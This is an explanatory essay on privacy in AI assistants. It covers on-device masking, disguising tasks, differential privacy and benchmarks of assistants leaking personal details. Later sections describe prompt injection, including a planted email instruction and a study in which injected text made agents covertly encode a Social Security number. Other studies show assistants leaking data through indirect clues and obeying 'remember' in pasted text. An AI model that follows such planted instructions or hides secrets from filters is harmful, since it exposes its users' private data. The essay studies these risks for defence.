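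On a set of writing tasks, a local model with 1 billion parameters scored 7.52 for personalization alone and 7.55 with this help. A 70-billion-parameter model given all the user's data scored 8.82. The help mattered more for explaining film recommendations, where it raised the local model's score from 6.88 to 7.98, but the large model scored 9.24. In both cases, general advice improved personalization much less than letting a capable model read the data. The choice of style also reveals a little about the user to the cloud, because it depends on private data.

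### Planning over placeholders

Masking lets the cloud model work with the structure of the records without receiving every value. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who has $1,234 in the bank and owes $1,000 in rent. To plan how to calculate what she will have left, the cloud model only has to be told that one number is a balance and the other is a rent. It can reply with "subtract(BALANCE, RENT)", and Alice's device does the subtraction.

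For a longer task, PAAC works as follows:

1. The user sets a policy, a checklist of the kinds of information that count as sensitive.
2. A small model on the device marks the sensitive parts of the request and proposes a placeholder for each.
3. Ordinary software tests the proposal by putting the values back. If this reproduces the original text exactly, the software adds all the pairs to a registry. Otherwise, it adds only those whose values really occur in the text.
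4. The software replaces every value in the registry with its placeholder. It never deletes an entry, so once the registry contains "Ben", it masks his name even if the local model later overlooks it.
5. The cloud model reads the masked text, plans the next step and names a tool to use.
6. The device restores the real values and runs the tool. The local model condenses the result into a few findings, which the device masks before sending them to the cloud.
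7. The two models continue until both judge the task complete or they reach the limit of ten steps. The local model then writes the answer with the real values.

The registry makes up for a weakness of small models, which recognize sensitive text fairly well but often make mistakes when they have to copy the rest exactly.

Yuan and colleagues tested PAAC with Qwen3-4B as the local model and Gemini 3 Flash in the cloud. They used 50 airline and 115 retail customer-service tasks, plus 20 web-research tasks from GAIA. To measure leakage, they had three large models list the items the policy covered in each request, then used software to count how many still appeared word for word in the text sent to the cloud.

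The main comparisons were with PAPILLON, in which a local model paraphrases the whole request, and PRISM, which finds sensitive items using fixed rules and replaces them with random values. The table shows average results across the three benchmarks under the strictest policy, for the version of PAAC that plans several branches at once.

| System | Accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| PAAC | 58% | 18% |
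| PAPILLON | 43% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with rule-based masking | 39% | 39% |
| PRISM | 25% | 53% |

Yuan and colleagues report that PAAC improved accuracy by 15 to 36% (apparently percentage points) and reduced leakage by a factor of 2 to 6 compared with earlier device-cloud systems. The accuracy gains vary a lot by task. On the airline tasks, PAAC scored only 2 points higher than PAPILLON and 10 points lower than Gemini with rule-based masking, and neither difference was statistically significant.

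No masking system can protect an item that it fails to recognize. If the local model finds a share *r* of the sensitive items, then

$$\text{leakage}\ \ge\ 1-r$$

however well the software hides the items it did find. In a separate test on 1,000 texts with labelled personal details, PAAC's leakage was 9.7% overall and 23.4% for credentials.

The measure also counts only exact words. When Yuan and colleagues asked Gemini to work out the hidden values from the masked text, it recovered 0.7% of the numbers in one benchmark and none of the names in another. They did not test what Gemini could infer about the user from the remaining text, and they deliberately do not protect what a placeholder's label reveals.

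### Ana's request after masking

Suppose Ana's policy covers the names of people, businesses and products, as well as prices. Her phone leaves days and times readable so that the cloud model can plan. The model might receive this text:

> Plan a dinner for USER, PERSON_1 and PERSON_2 in the next two weeks.
>
> Calendar: Tuesday 9:00, CLINIC_1. Friday 9:00, CLINIC_1. Next Tuesday 9:00, CLINIC_1.
>
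> Email: receipt from PHARMACY_1 for MEDICINE_1, PRICE_1. Receipt from RESTAURANT_1, PRICE_2.
>
> Group chat: USER wrote, "No wine for me." PERSON_1 wrote, "Can't do Thursday, I have therapy."

Every name is gone, but the labels still show all three clues about Ana, so the estimated probability that she is pregnant remains 83%. The model provider can identify her without her name in the text, because she is signed in to her account.

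Because PAAC uses the same placeholder each time, the text shows that all three visits were to one clinic, which makes the pattern easier to see. In the MemJoin experiment, disclosure fell when researchers used labels that changed from one clause to the next. But an assistant that used such labels would struggle to plan a dinner, because it couldn't tell which messages came from the same friend.

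Using vaguer labels or removing details protects Ana better. The table uses the same starting odds as before, and its figures for how much each clue still reveals are illustrative guesses.

| What the phone sends | Likelihood ratios: visits, receipt, wine | Probability that Ana is pregnant |
|---|---|---|
| The masked text above | 8, 6, 5 | 83% |
| The same text with vague labels, such as PLACE_1 and PRODUCT_1 | 2, 1, 5 | 17% |
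| Her free evenings and the message about wine | 1, 1, 5 | 9% |
| Her free evenings and "somewhere with good soft drinks" | 1, 1, 2 | 4% |

The last version should produce just as good a dinner, because the nine a.m. clinic visits and the receipt don't affect it. But the local model has to interpret the request well enough to pick out the relevant data, which is part of the work the cloud model was supposed to do.

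Masking can also hide facts that the cloud model would have used. If RESTAURANT_1 is a well-known trattoria, the model can't use what it knows about the place. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem for travel planning, where the cloud model depends on search and map tools if it doesn't know the destination. One of their test questions masks the words "watermelon seeds", so the cloud model sees only "What happens to you if you eat ENTITY_NOUN_1?"

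Masking a request to Gemini would do little to protect Dev's privacy, because Google already has his mail and calendar. It could in principle match the masked receipt to the original in his mailbox.

### Disclosure over several messages

People often reveal personal details gradually, giving their name in one message, their city in another and their employer in a third. Software that checks each message separately can miss the combination, even though the cloud model usually receives the whole conversation with every new message.

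Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, proposes a running score for this risk. The software gives each type of information *v* a weight *w*(*v*), such as 0.6 for a name, 0.5 for a location, 0.3 for an organization and 0.85 for a medical condition. It then increases each weight according to deg(*v*), the number of other types that have appeared in the conversation:

$$\text{score} = \sum_v w(v)\,\bigl(1 + 0.3\,\deg(v)\bigr)$$

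A name and a location together score 1.1 × 1.3 = 1.43. Adding an employer raises the score to 1.4 × 1.6 = 2.24. When the score reaches a threshold (2 in the main test), the software replaces the real details throughout the conversation with consistent false ones. It restores the real details in the replies the user sees.

Panjwani tested CAMP on four synthetic conversations of 7 to 10 messages. A standard tool that checked each message separately let through three to six types of personal information per conversation, while CAMP reportedly let through none. That result is hard to reconcile with CAMP's design, which sends messages unmasked until the score reaches the threshold, except for a few items such as card numbers that it always blocks. Rewriting the conversation later cannot take back what the provider has already received and may have logged.

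Another weakness is the weighting, which gives a name and a medical condition together a score of only 1.45 × 1.3 = 1.89. Ana could therefore give her name, say that she is pregnant and have both sent to the cloud. CAMP also tracks each session separately, whereas a provider that keeps chats can combine them over years. A better version would mask sensitive details from the first message and keep its registry on the device between sessions.

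### Hiding what the task is for

Sometimes the task itself reveals what the user wants to keep private. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a health authority that asks a cloud model how to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Even if the authority removes every name and number, the request suggests a public-health emergency.

The PriCon system disguises the problem before sending it to the cloud model. A local model first restates the problem as abstract mathematics about groups that need limited resources, then turns that into another story. The hospitals become computing jobs, and the medical supplies become graphics chips. The cloud model explains how to allocate the chips, and the local model applies the method to the hospitals using a private table that matches the two stories.

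The request still shows that someone wants to allocate scarce resources. PriCon can hide that too by changing the type of problem. It represents each possible way of dividing the supplies as a path through a network. Each step assigns some units to one hospital, and the step is longer if that hospital gets less than it needs. The shortest path is the best allocation, so PriCon can send the cloud model only a question about routing messages through a communication network.

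Wang and colleagues tested PriCon on 100 reasoning, planning and coding tasks that their local models could not solve alone. They asked the cloud model to guess each task's setting and purpose from everything it had received.

| Method | How often the first guess was right |
|---|---|
| Removing sensitive values | 93–99% |
| Hiding the request among 5 or 20 decoys | 3–30% |
| PriCon, hiding both setting and purpose | 0% |

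Every method, including sending the request openly, produced correct solutions every time, so the tasks were probably so easy for the cloud model that any loss of quality wouldn't show. PriCon needed about six to seven exchanges per task instead of one, and three to five times as many tokens. The "local" models were also more capable than those that run on a phone. One was GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI offers only as a cloud service.

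PriCon could disguise the search for an evening when Ana and her friends are free, but not the choice of restaurant, because the question sent to the cloud model has to mention restaurants. Wang and colleagues note the same limit for questions about a particular medicine, which they would answer from a local source of information. Ana doesn't mind the provider knowing that she is planning a dinner, so PriCon would be more useful to someone planning to leave a job or close a business.

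### Adding calibrated noise

Differential privacy limits how much a single item can affect what an observer receives. A randomized method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′ that differ in one protected item, and any set of outputs *S*,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]$$

Smaller values of the parameter ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. Seeing the output can change an observer's odds between two possible values of the item by a factor of at most *e*^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 148 when ε is 5.

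For text, Gaikwad (2025), in *AVEC*, uses randomized response. If a word has *k* possible values, the phone sends the true one with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+k-1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Suppose Ana is free on Friday and her phone adds noise to the day, so *k* is 7. With ε at 1, the cloud model receives "Friday" only 31% of the time, and the dinner will probably be on the wrong day. With ε at 5, it receives "Friday" 96% of the time, but the noise then hides very little.

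Privacy losses add up over several items. If the phone applied noise with ε = 1 to each of Ana's three clues, the clues together could multiply the odds that she is pregnant by at most *e*³, or about 20, instead of 240 without noise. The probability could then rise to no more than 29%. This limit holds only if the noise hides whether she visited a clinic at all. Randomizing only the clinic's name would leave the estimate at 83%.

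AVEC gives each user a total privacy budget and uses part of it for each query sent to the cloud. Its formula gives more sensitive queries a larger ε and therefore less noise, although they would seem to need more. Gaikwad presents the work as a position paper and tested AVEC only in simulation, without real language models.

Yuan and colleagues did test noise with a real model, on school mathematics problems. With the same software detecting the numbers, placeholders gave 86% accuracy and 9.7% leakage, while noise gave 62 to 70% accuracy and about 24 to 26% leakage. A model can't do arithmetic on a placeholder, so it has to call a tool, but it will calculate with a false number. If noise changes Alice's balance to $1,500 and her rent to $980, the model may answer $520.

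### Is it worth the loss of quality?

All of these systems depend on software the user can trust, usually on the user's own device. Malware on Ana's phone could read PAAC's registry along with the other data there. PAAC and PriCon also assume an honest-but-curious cloud provider. A dishonest provider could do more damage to PAAC, because the device restores real values before it runs the tools the cloud model requests. The provider could have its model request a visit to a website the provider controls, with Ana's details in the address.

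The tests used customer-service records, puzzles, writing tasks and synthetic conversations, not real mailboxes. This material is generally tidier than years of email from hundreds of people, so a local model might well miss more in a real inbox.

Private cloud processing avoids the loss of quality from masking, because a server that passes attestation can read the full text. Yuan and colleagues did not test such a service, but PAAC's results without masking are a reasonable stand-in. The same version of PAAC averaged 80% accuracy without masking and 58% under the strictest policy. All of the drop came from the customer-service tasks, where rules often depend on exact details. The local part of an airline or GAIA task also took about 45 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro computer and used up to 7.5 GB of memory, nearly all that an 8 GB phone has.

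If Ana can use a well-designed private cloud, heavy masking is probably not worth losing that much accuracy. Masking is more attractive with an ordinary cloud provider, especially for account numbers and friends' names, which the model seldom needs. Removing irrelevant items makes sense with either, because someone who broke into the private server while it was planning her dinner could not read a pharmacy receipt that her phone had never sent.

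## What the assistant gives away when it acts

Even if Ana's phone never sends her records to a model provider, it can still reveal what is in them. To arrange the dinner, the assistant has to find a restaurant, book a table and write to her friends. Each step sends someone else text that the assistant wrote after reading her mail, calendar and chats.

In June 2026, the day after Apple announced its new Siri, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that private processing is therefore not private enough. His argument runs as follows:

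1. An assistant is useful because it can already read its user's messages, mail and calendar.
2. To get things done, it also has to query outside services and write to people.
3. What it sends depends on what it has read, so each query or message carries some of the private data.
4. Hiding the processing from the provider therefore does not keep the data private.

Green's example is a business dinner for six. The assistant searches the user's messages to learn when the guests are in town and finds that one of them, Mike, is allergic to Szechuan peppercorn. The same messages reveal that Mike is having an affair. The assistant then looks for a suitable restaurant with a free table, books it and sends the invitations.

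A carefully designed assistant would search only for a table for six at a restaurant that doesn't use a particular spice. A carelessly designed one might send thirty facts about the guests to a public model and ask for a recommendation. Green considers the second design natural because the public model would probably be more capable than the private one. The company running the public model would then learn things from private conversations, even if the private servers had worked perfectly.

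Green accepts that systems such as Private Cloud Compute probably stop the company that runs the model from reading the data. But an assistant limited to such a system, with no way to contact outside services, could summarize messages and draft replies but not book anything.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is true but leaves open how much each message reveals. A search for an Italian restaurant with a table for three on Friday reveals almost nothing about Ana, while a list of thirty facts could reveal a great deal. How much the conclusion matters depends on how much assistants disclose in practice.

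### Does Siri search the internet?

A reader commented under Green's article that Green had misunderstood how Siri AI works. The reader said that the phone coordinates each request and uses cloud models only when it needs them. The reader added that the models have no direct access to the public internet, and that general knowledge comes from an index Apple compiles from the web in advance. If that is right, a question about Mike's allergy would not reach an outside search engine.

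Apple's documentation supports the first claim. The other claims are harder to confirm because Apple's promise to keep Siri's index on the device covers the user's own content, not facts about the wider world. The World Cup schedule in Apple's June demonstration could have come from a live search or an index of the web. The reader had not kept the sources for these claims and could only guess that Siri would make bookings through apps on the phone.

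Even if the reply is correct, the list of recipients only gets shorter. Apple would still receive any query sent to an index on its servers, the booking app would receive the reservation, and Ana's friends would receive the invitation.

### What models include in messages

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested whether models leave out personal details that a recipient shouldn't have. They generated 10 fictional people with about 147 details each, then gave a model all of one person's details and a task, such as writing to a landlord about a lease. GPT-5 labelled each detail as necessary or inappropriate for the task, answering as people with three different attitudes to privacy. The researchers used only the labels on which all three agreed. Another model checked which details each message contained.

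Of the eight models tested, Qwen-3 32B revealed the most, giving away 69% of the details at least once where they didn't belong. The figure was 44% for Claude Sonnet 4, 25% for GPT-5 and 15% for GPT-4o, which also left out more of what the recipients needed. One message to a college financial aid office mentioned a higher dose of blood pressure medicine, and another gave a divorce case number to an employer's benefits coordinator.

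These percentages count a detail as leaked if it appeared inappropriately even once across about 46 tasks per person, each attempted five times, so the 69% figure is not the share of messages that leaked something. A detail with a 0.1% chance of leaking in any one message has about a 21% chance of leaking in at least one of 230. GPT-5's measured rate rose in a similar way, from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% with five attempts at each. The cumulative figure matters more to someone who uses an assistant for years, although the leaks would go to many different recipients.

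GPT-5 often identified the right topic but not the right details. When writing to the financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial details but also revealed 14% of the unnecessary ones. Stricter instructions reduced the leaks but also made GPT-5 omit information that the recipient needed.

PersistBench, the source of the 53% median failure rate mentioned at the start, measures whether irrelevant memories affect an answer to the user. Pulipaka and colleagues found failure rates from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. They counted a case as a failure if any of three answers went wrong. Memories about education affected answers to health questions especially often. If an answer to Ana includes an irrelevant memory, only she sees it, but others could see it if she forwarded the answer or if the assistant included such a memory in a message to a friend.

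### Clues that don't name the secret

A message can also reveal a fact without stating it. If Ana's assistant asks the restaurant for pasteurized cheese, fully cooked food and a table near the toilets, the person reading the message might well guess that she is pregnant.

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of leakage in newer models. They gave each of 10 fictional users 27 ordinary memories and added three records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, a religion or debt. The model then answered a routine request about a hotel, a journey or a meal. A second model read only the reply and guessed the user's private attributes.

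The researchers counted only tasks the assistant could complete without using the sensitive records. They also subtracted the rate at which the second model guessed correctly when the records were absent, so lucky guesses did not inflate the result. The table shows how often at least one of five replies stated the fact, and how often at least one let the second model guess it correctly on the first try. The last two columns are for an assistant that was also told not to overshare.

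| Model | Stated | Guessed | Stated, with privacy instruction | Guessed, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The privacy instruction almost eliminated explicit disclosure in three of the five models, but many of the clues remained. Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer also reduced explicit disclosure much more than it reduced the clues. The instruction had little effect on usefulness. GPT-6.1 Sol satisfied all the user's necessary requirements in 94.8% of cases with the instruction and 95.1% without it. The trade-off between privacy and usefulness was worse for GPT-5 in CIMemories, but the tasks differ too much to show that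 newer models reveal less.

Many of the clues came from helpful requests that the assistant made without being asked. Huang and colleagues count every such inference as a privacy violation, which seems too strict, since a traveller with diabetes may be glad the assistant asked for a fridge in the room. They suggest that the assistant ask for the fridge without mentioning medicine, and get the user's approval if the message could still reveal something sensitive. Ana might not care what a waiter guesses, but she would probably want to check a message to the colleague organizing a company dinner.

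### Patterns in text and choices

Some leaks are invisible to an ordinary reader. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a secret number and told them to protect it. The models refused to reveal the number when asked, but some also avoided it in harmless tasks, such as listing numbers. By training software to recognize such patterns, the researchers recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus. Opus leaked more when the instructions to protect the number were more emphatic.

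They also tested whether ordinary messages reveal which memories a model has received, using 15 memories of one fictional person and Claude Opus 4.6. Their software detected 64% of the memories that were present but wrongly reported 32% of those that were absent, so a positive result was only twice as likely when the memory was there. If the same rates applied to a memory that Ana is pregnant, one positive result would raise the estimate from 2% to about 4%. With a stricter threshold, the software detected only 14% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 2.4% of those that were absent. A positive result would then raise the estimate from 2% to about 11%.

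This clue is weak, and the observer has to know which model the assistant uses and study it beforehand. But because the clue exists, checking a message for sensitive words can't prove that the message reveals nothing.

An assistant's choices can reveal what it has stored about its user. If Ana's assistant declines a wine tasting, chooses a juice bar and later orders alcohol-free drinks for a picnic, someone who sees all three decisions could infer that she avoids alcohol. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that an outsider can infer stored facts through ordinary requests, without access to the account or the stored records. They tested memory services from Google, Amazon and the company Mem0, using 20 facts that each service had retained about fictional users. With at most three requests per fact, their method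 recovered half of the facts, and half of its inferences were correct.

Outsiders could still recover much of this information after the assistant's responses were filtered. A stronger defence that tracked requests over time reduced the leakage but made the assistant less useful. Some leakage seems unavoidable, because personalization lets stored facts influence the assistant's choices. It would also happen with a local model if outsiders could interact with the assistant repeatedly.

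### Sorting memories and checking the audience

Giving the model fewer memories reduces leakage, but software has to choose which ones to leave out. Pulipaka and colleagues supplied only memories whose embeddings were similar to the question's. At the strictest setting, leakage across topics fell from 50% to zero, but the assistant failed to use helpful memories properly in 97% of cases, up from 20%. Having another model choose the memories worked better. Leakage fell to 31%, while failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%.

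Another approach is to keep all the memories but organize them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups them under headings such as health, family and schedule, and lets a model add headings where needed. Across seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, average leakage on PersistBench fell by 8.8 percentage points, from about 56% to 47%, and the models used helpful memories slightly better. This improvement takes little effort, but the models still fail in nearly half of these deliberately difficult cases. Grouping also works less well for memories that belong under several headings, as Ana's message about wine might.

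A stricter approach is to check who will see the result before the model receives a memory. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, labels each memory *F* with its audience, Aud(*F*), the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. If *V* is the set of people in the current conversation, the assistant may use the memory only if

$$V \subseteq \text{Aud}(F)$$

Ana's friends were in the chat where she turned down wine, so the assistant could use that message when writing in the same chat. It could not use the clinic visits in her calendar there, because her friends couldn't see her calendar. If the assistant can't determine who is present, it uses only public information.

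In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the model's context, though Liu calls this evidence preliminary. The rule guarantees this result if the software applies it correctly, but it doesn't cover what the assistant does next. If Ana asks for the dinner in a private conversation, she is the only person present, so the rule lets the assistant use everything and then write to her friends.

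The assistant could treat the friends as present as soon as it starts an invitation to them. But then it couldn't use Ana's calendar to suggest Friday, so this rule would need the same kind of exceptions as the one for synced calendars.

### Instructions from strangers

Someone can also trick the assistant into giving away personal data through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in an email, web page or document that the assistant will read. Language models receive their user's instructions and other people's text in the same context, and they sometimes follow instructions in that text. For example, a restaurant's promotional email could contain an instruction for assistants to include the guest's recent appointments in the booking.

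The "lethal trifecta", a term from the programmer Simon Willison, is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Ana's assistant has all three, because it can read her mailbox, anyone can email her, and it can send messages.

Running the model on Ana's phone removes none of them. The attack works through the text the assistant reads and the permissions it has, wherever the processing happens. A private cloud server could pass every security check and still process the stranger's instruction. Turning off the internet stops data from leaving, but only until Ana reconnects to send the invitation.

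Fairoze and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on a personal agent whose files contained an invented Social Security number. The planted instructions made the agent disguise the number as a harmless feature of its reply. Neither model tested disclosed the number when asked for it directly, but the attack recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini never wrote the number openly, so a filter searching for those digits would have missed it.

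Commercial assistants can treat someone else's words as instructions even when nobody intends an attack. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026, using fictional people. When a fictional user wanted only help with pasted text, phrases such as "remember" in that text increased the share of personal details that Copilot stored from 40% to 65%.

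Of the five assistants in the audit, only Gemini sent emails by itself. Its emails revealed the stored detail being tested in 31.9% of cases, and 59 of the 83 details leaked at least once, including a miscarriage and an immigration status. This shows that a widely used assistant can send a stored memory to someone else, but the 31.9% is not an estimate for everyday email, because the audit allows for outside content crafted by an attacker. Users can't easily prevent such leaks by checking the assistant's list of memories, because asking about specific details uncovered about 21 percentage points more of them, on average, than the visible lists did.

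Most of the defences that companies offered in 2026 each restrict one part of the trifecta. OpenAI's "lockdown mode" limits ChatGPT's web searches, because a search could carry text from a user's documents. Signal's block on assistants keeps private messages away from them. Siri would have fewer ways to send data out if it can act only through installed apps, as Green's reader believes.

An assistant can also show the user each message before sending it. This works well when the message contains a Social Security number, but a user can easily approve a request for pasteurized cheese without realizing that it may reveal a pregnancy. None of these measures makes the model itself immune to prompt injection. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that Muse Spark, like many competing models, is susceptible to it when acting as an agent.

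### Who writes the assistant's instructions

The company that makes an assistant also gives it instructions, usually sent with each request and hidden from the user. Green argues that these instructions, perhaps with some extra training, largely determine whether the assistant serves its user, an advertiser or the state. Even well-intentioned training can make an assistant reveal more than it should. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model trained to be more helpful may add sensitive details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

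Advertising is the simpler case. A company that makes the assistant and runs the search engine it uses could instruct the assistant to write detailed queries, which would also produce better answers. The company would then learn from those queries about interests that users had mentioned only in encrypted chats. Green finds it hard to believe that the heads of large technology companies haven't noticed this opportunity, but he offers no evidence that any of them has used it. Google's change to its advertising terms in October does show that a company can find a new use for information its assistant has already extracted.

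A government might want the assistant to look for crimes and report them. Green argues that British rules for encrypted messengers already require something close to this, and that the European Commission has considered similar proposals. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but a company could choose to search its users' data and pass on what it found. In 2021 Apple proposed checking users' photos for child sexual abuse material, but it later abandoned the plan.

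The maker of Ana's phone could already search her files, but an assistant makes this much easier. Apple had to design a special system to recognize one kind of illegal image, whereas an assistant that already understands messages, receipts and calendars might need only another sentence in its instructions. The company could use that sentence to search for tax fraud or a planned protest as easily as for child abuse. Outsiders might also struggle to notice the change, since the assistant normally reads private data and contacts servers.

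Green concludes that cryptography can't protect users from a maker who gives the assistant bad instructions, and that they have to rely on law, politics and commercial incentives. This is slightly too pessimistic. If a private cloud includes the instructions in the software it publishes, researchers can read them, and the company can't secretly substitute others for one user. People who run an open model on their own computer can write the instructions themselves. Ana uses the assistant built into her phone, however, so its maker writes the instructions and can change them in any update.
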